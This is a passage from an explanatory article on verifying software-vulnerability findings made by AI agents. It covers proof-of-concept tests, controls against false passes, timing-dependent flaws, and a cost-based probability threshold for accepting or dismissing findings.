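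Checking can only remove findings, so it can't recover bugs that the search missed. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses one group of agents to try to disprove findings and a fresh agent to verify those that remain. It estimates that a single run finds about half of the bugs that several runs find together. If the checking step accepted 80% of the real findings, a single run would deliver only about 40% of the bugs that several runs find.

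### What a proof of concept settles

The Ethereum Foundation requires a finding to be reproducible, which means someone other than its author must be able to make the real code fail. Each agent must also write down in advance which property the code should keep, how an attacker might break it, and what visible result would prove the break.

The foundation has disclosed one bug from this work, which a remote attacker could use to crash part of the network software that Ethereum uses. Baxevanis withholds the acceptance rates, saying that they depend more on the target than on the method. The account offers useful practical advice but no measure of how well the method works.

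In the image-parser example, a good test would put an image with a 5,000-byte comment in a folder and let the program draw a thumbnail. If the thumbnail process crashes, the flaw exists and a real file can reach it through `make_thumbnail`, so the agents no longer need to argue about callers. They could still debate whether an attacker could run code and whether the project treats a crashed preview as a vulnerability, because the crash doesn't settle either question.

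Elastic finds that its tests confirm about half of the reports it tries to reproduce. In some of the remaining cases, the reporter had used an old version of the software. In others, the attack worked as described but the behaviour was intended, so the test alone couldn't settle whether the finding was real.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A test can also succeed without demonstrating the suspected flaw. In the wolfSSL campaign, Agarwal's agents flagged code in the library that might leak information about a nonce, a number that a cryptographic operation should use only once. Their proof of concept detected a leak, but the signal came from the test's own calculation of the nonce, not from wolfSSL. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour.

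Baxevanis lists two other ways a finding can wrongly pass a test, besides hand-built values that no attacker could deliver. A program may crash only in a debug build, which has extra checks that developers remove before release. A mathematical proof about the code may be valid but prove only something that would be true whatever the code did.

The team can catch many of these mistakes with a control, which means running the same test on a version of the program without the suspected flaw. If the test still reports a vulnerability, it must be detecting something else. The wolfSSL test would probably have failed this check, because its own calculation would have been there in both runs. A control won't catch a hand-built value, so another agent should also check that the test starts from something an attacker controls.

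### Tests that fail on real vulnerabilities

A failed test shows only that one attempt didn't work. The lcms2 flaw crashed several programs on Ubuntu, but Agarwal couldn't trigger it through Ghostscript, ImageMagick or Inkscape. Someone who tried only those three could easily have concluded that it was harmless. In the image-parser example, opening the file normally would lead to the same mistake, because `open_image` rejects it.

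Sometimes a test fails because the test itself is faulty. On CyberGym, a benchmark for reproducing known vulnerabilities, MDASH failed some tasks because it wrote its inputs for the wrong testing tool. Microsoft considers those attempts otherwise sound.

Flaws that depend on timing are especially hard to rule out. One of the Windows vulnerabilities MDASH found appears only if another part of the system releases a piece of memory within a very short interval. If each run of a test had a 1% chance of hitting the right moment, 100 runs would miss the flaw 37% of the time, and 300 runs would miss it 5% of the time.

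Some findings can't be tested, or can't be tested safely. A contradiction in a written standard gives an agent nothing to run, and testing a live service could damage it. Baxevanis adds that agents are poor at finding bugs in which every step is valid but the order is wrong. To find those bugs, the Ethereum team has agents suggest promising sequences and runs them with ordinary testing software.

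Requiring a working test for every accepted finding will produce false negatives. ProjectDiscovery reduces this problem in its security tool by letting the verifier return a separate verdict, "needs retry", when a test is inconclusive.

### How sure an arbiter needs to be

Even a good test leaves some doubt, so a team has to decide how probable a finding must be before it accepts it. This depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the finding is real, C_fp the cost of a false positive and C_fn the cost of a false negative. Accepting the finding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, because it is a mistake only if the finding is false. Dismissing it has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Accepting is cheaper when:

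(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

which is the same as:

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

A company checking its own payment system might decide that missing a vulnerability is nine times as bad as investigating a false finding. Its threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. A researcher who reports to a small volunteer project might decide that a false report is nine times as bad as a missed vulnerability, because a few wrong reports could persuade the maintainer to ignore all later ones. The researcher's threshold is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If a finding is 50% likely to be real, the company should investigate it, but the researcher shouldn't report it yet.

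The threshold also determines what kind of test is worth building. Suppose 20% of findings are real, and a test succeeds for half of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. A success raises the probability that a finding is real to 86%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. At their respective thresholds, the company would accept the finding even after a failure and the researcher would hold it back even after a success, so the test wouldn't change either decision.

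The researcher needs a test that rarely succeeds on false findings. If it succeeded on only 1% of them, a success would raise the probability that the finding is real to 93%, high enough to report it. The company needs a test that rarely fails on real findings. If the original test succeeded on 70% of them instead of half, a failure would lower the probability to 7%, and the company could dismiss the finding.

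### Which side should bear the burden of proof

If a finding starts below the threshold, the arbiter should dismiss it unless the pessimistic agent provides enough evidence. If it starts above, the arbiter should accept it unless the optimistic agent does. The likelihood ratio shows how strong that evidence has to be:

| Share of findings that are real | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
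| 5% | Pessimistic agent needs a ratio above 2.1 | Pessimistic agent needs a ratio above 171 |
| 20% | Optimistic agent needs a ratio below 0.44 | Pessimistic agent needs a ratio above 36 |

At the high threshold, the pessimistic agent has the burden of proof in both queues. Argument alone will rarely meet it, but a running test may. At the low threshold, the burden moves to the optimistic agent as the base rate rises from 5% to 20%, so a company with the second queue should instruct its arbiter to accept a finding unless the optimistic agent can refute it.

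Many systems do the opposite. ProjectDiscovery's verifier treats every finding as a false positive by default, and Refute-or-Promote requires a plausible attack before a candidate can leave stage A. These rules make sense for someone about to send reports to outside maintainers, but a company that applied them to its own payment system could dismiss findings it should investigate.

A team can also refer uncertain findings to a person, which is worthwhile when the review costs less than the expected cost of either verdict. Suppose the reviewer is always right, a review costs 0.5, and the cheaper mistake costs 1 and the other 9. The company should refer findings with a probability between about 6% and 50%, and the researcher should refer those between 50% and 94%. With the original test, the company would refer a finding after a failed test, and the researcher would do so after a successful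 one.

The probabilities in these calculations should come from the team's own results on findings with known outcomes, since an agent's stated confidence may be a poor guide. The calculations also need a fair estimate of severity. A team may reasonably use a lower threshold for critical findings because missing one would do more harm. But if the agent that reports a finding also rates its severity, an inflated rating lowers the threshold for that finding. The arbiter should therefore decide the severity separately before choosing the threshold.
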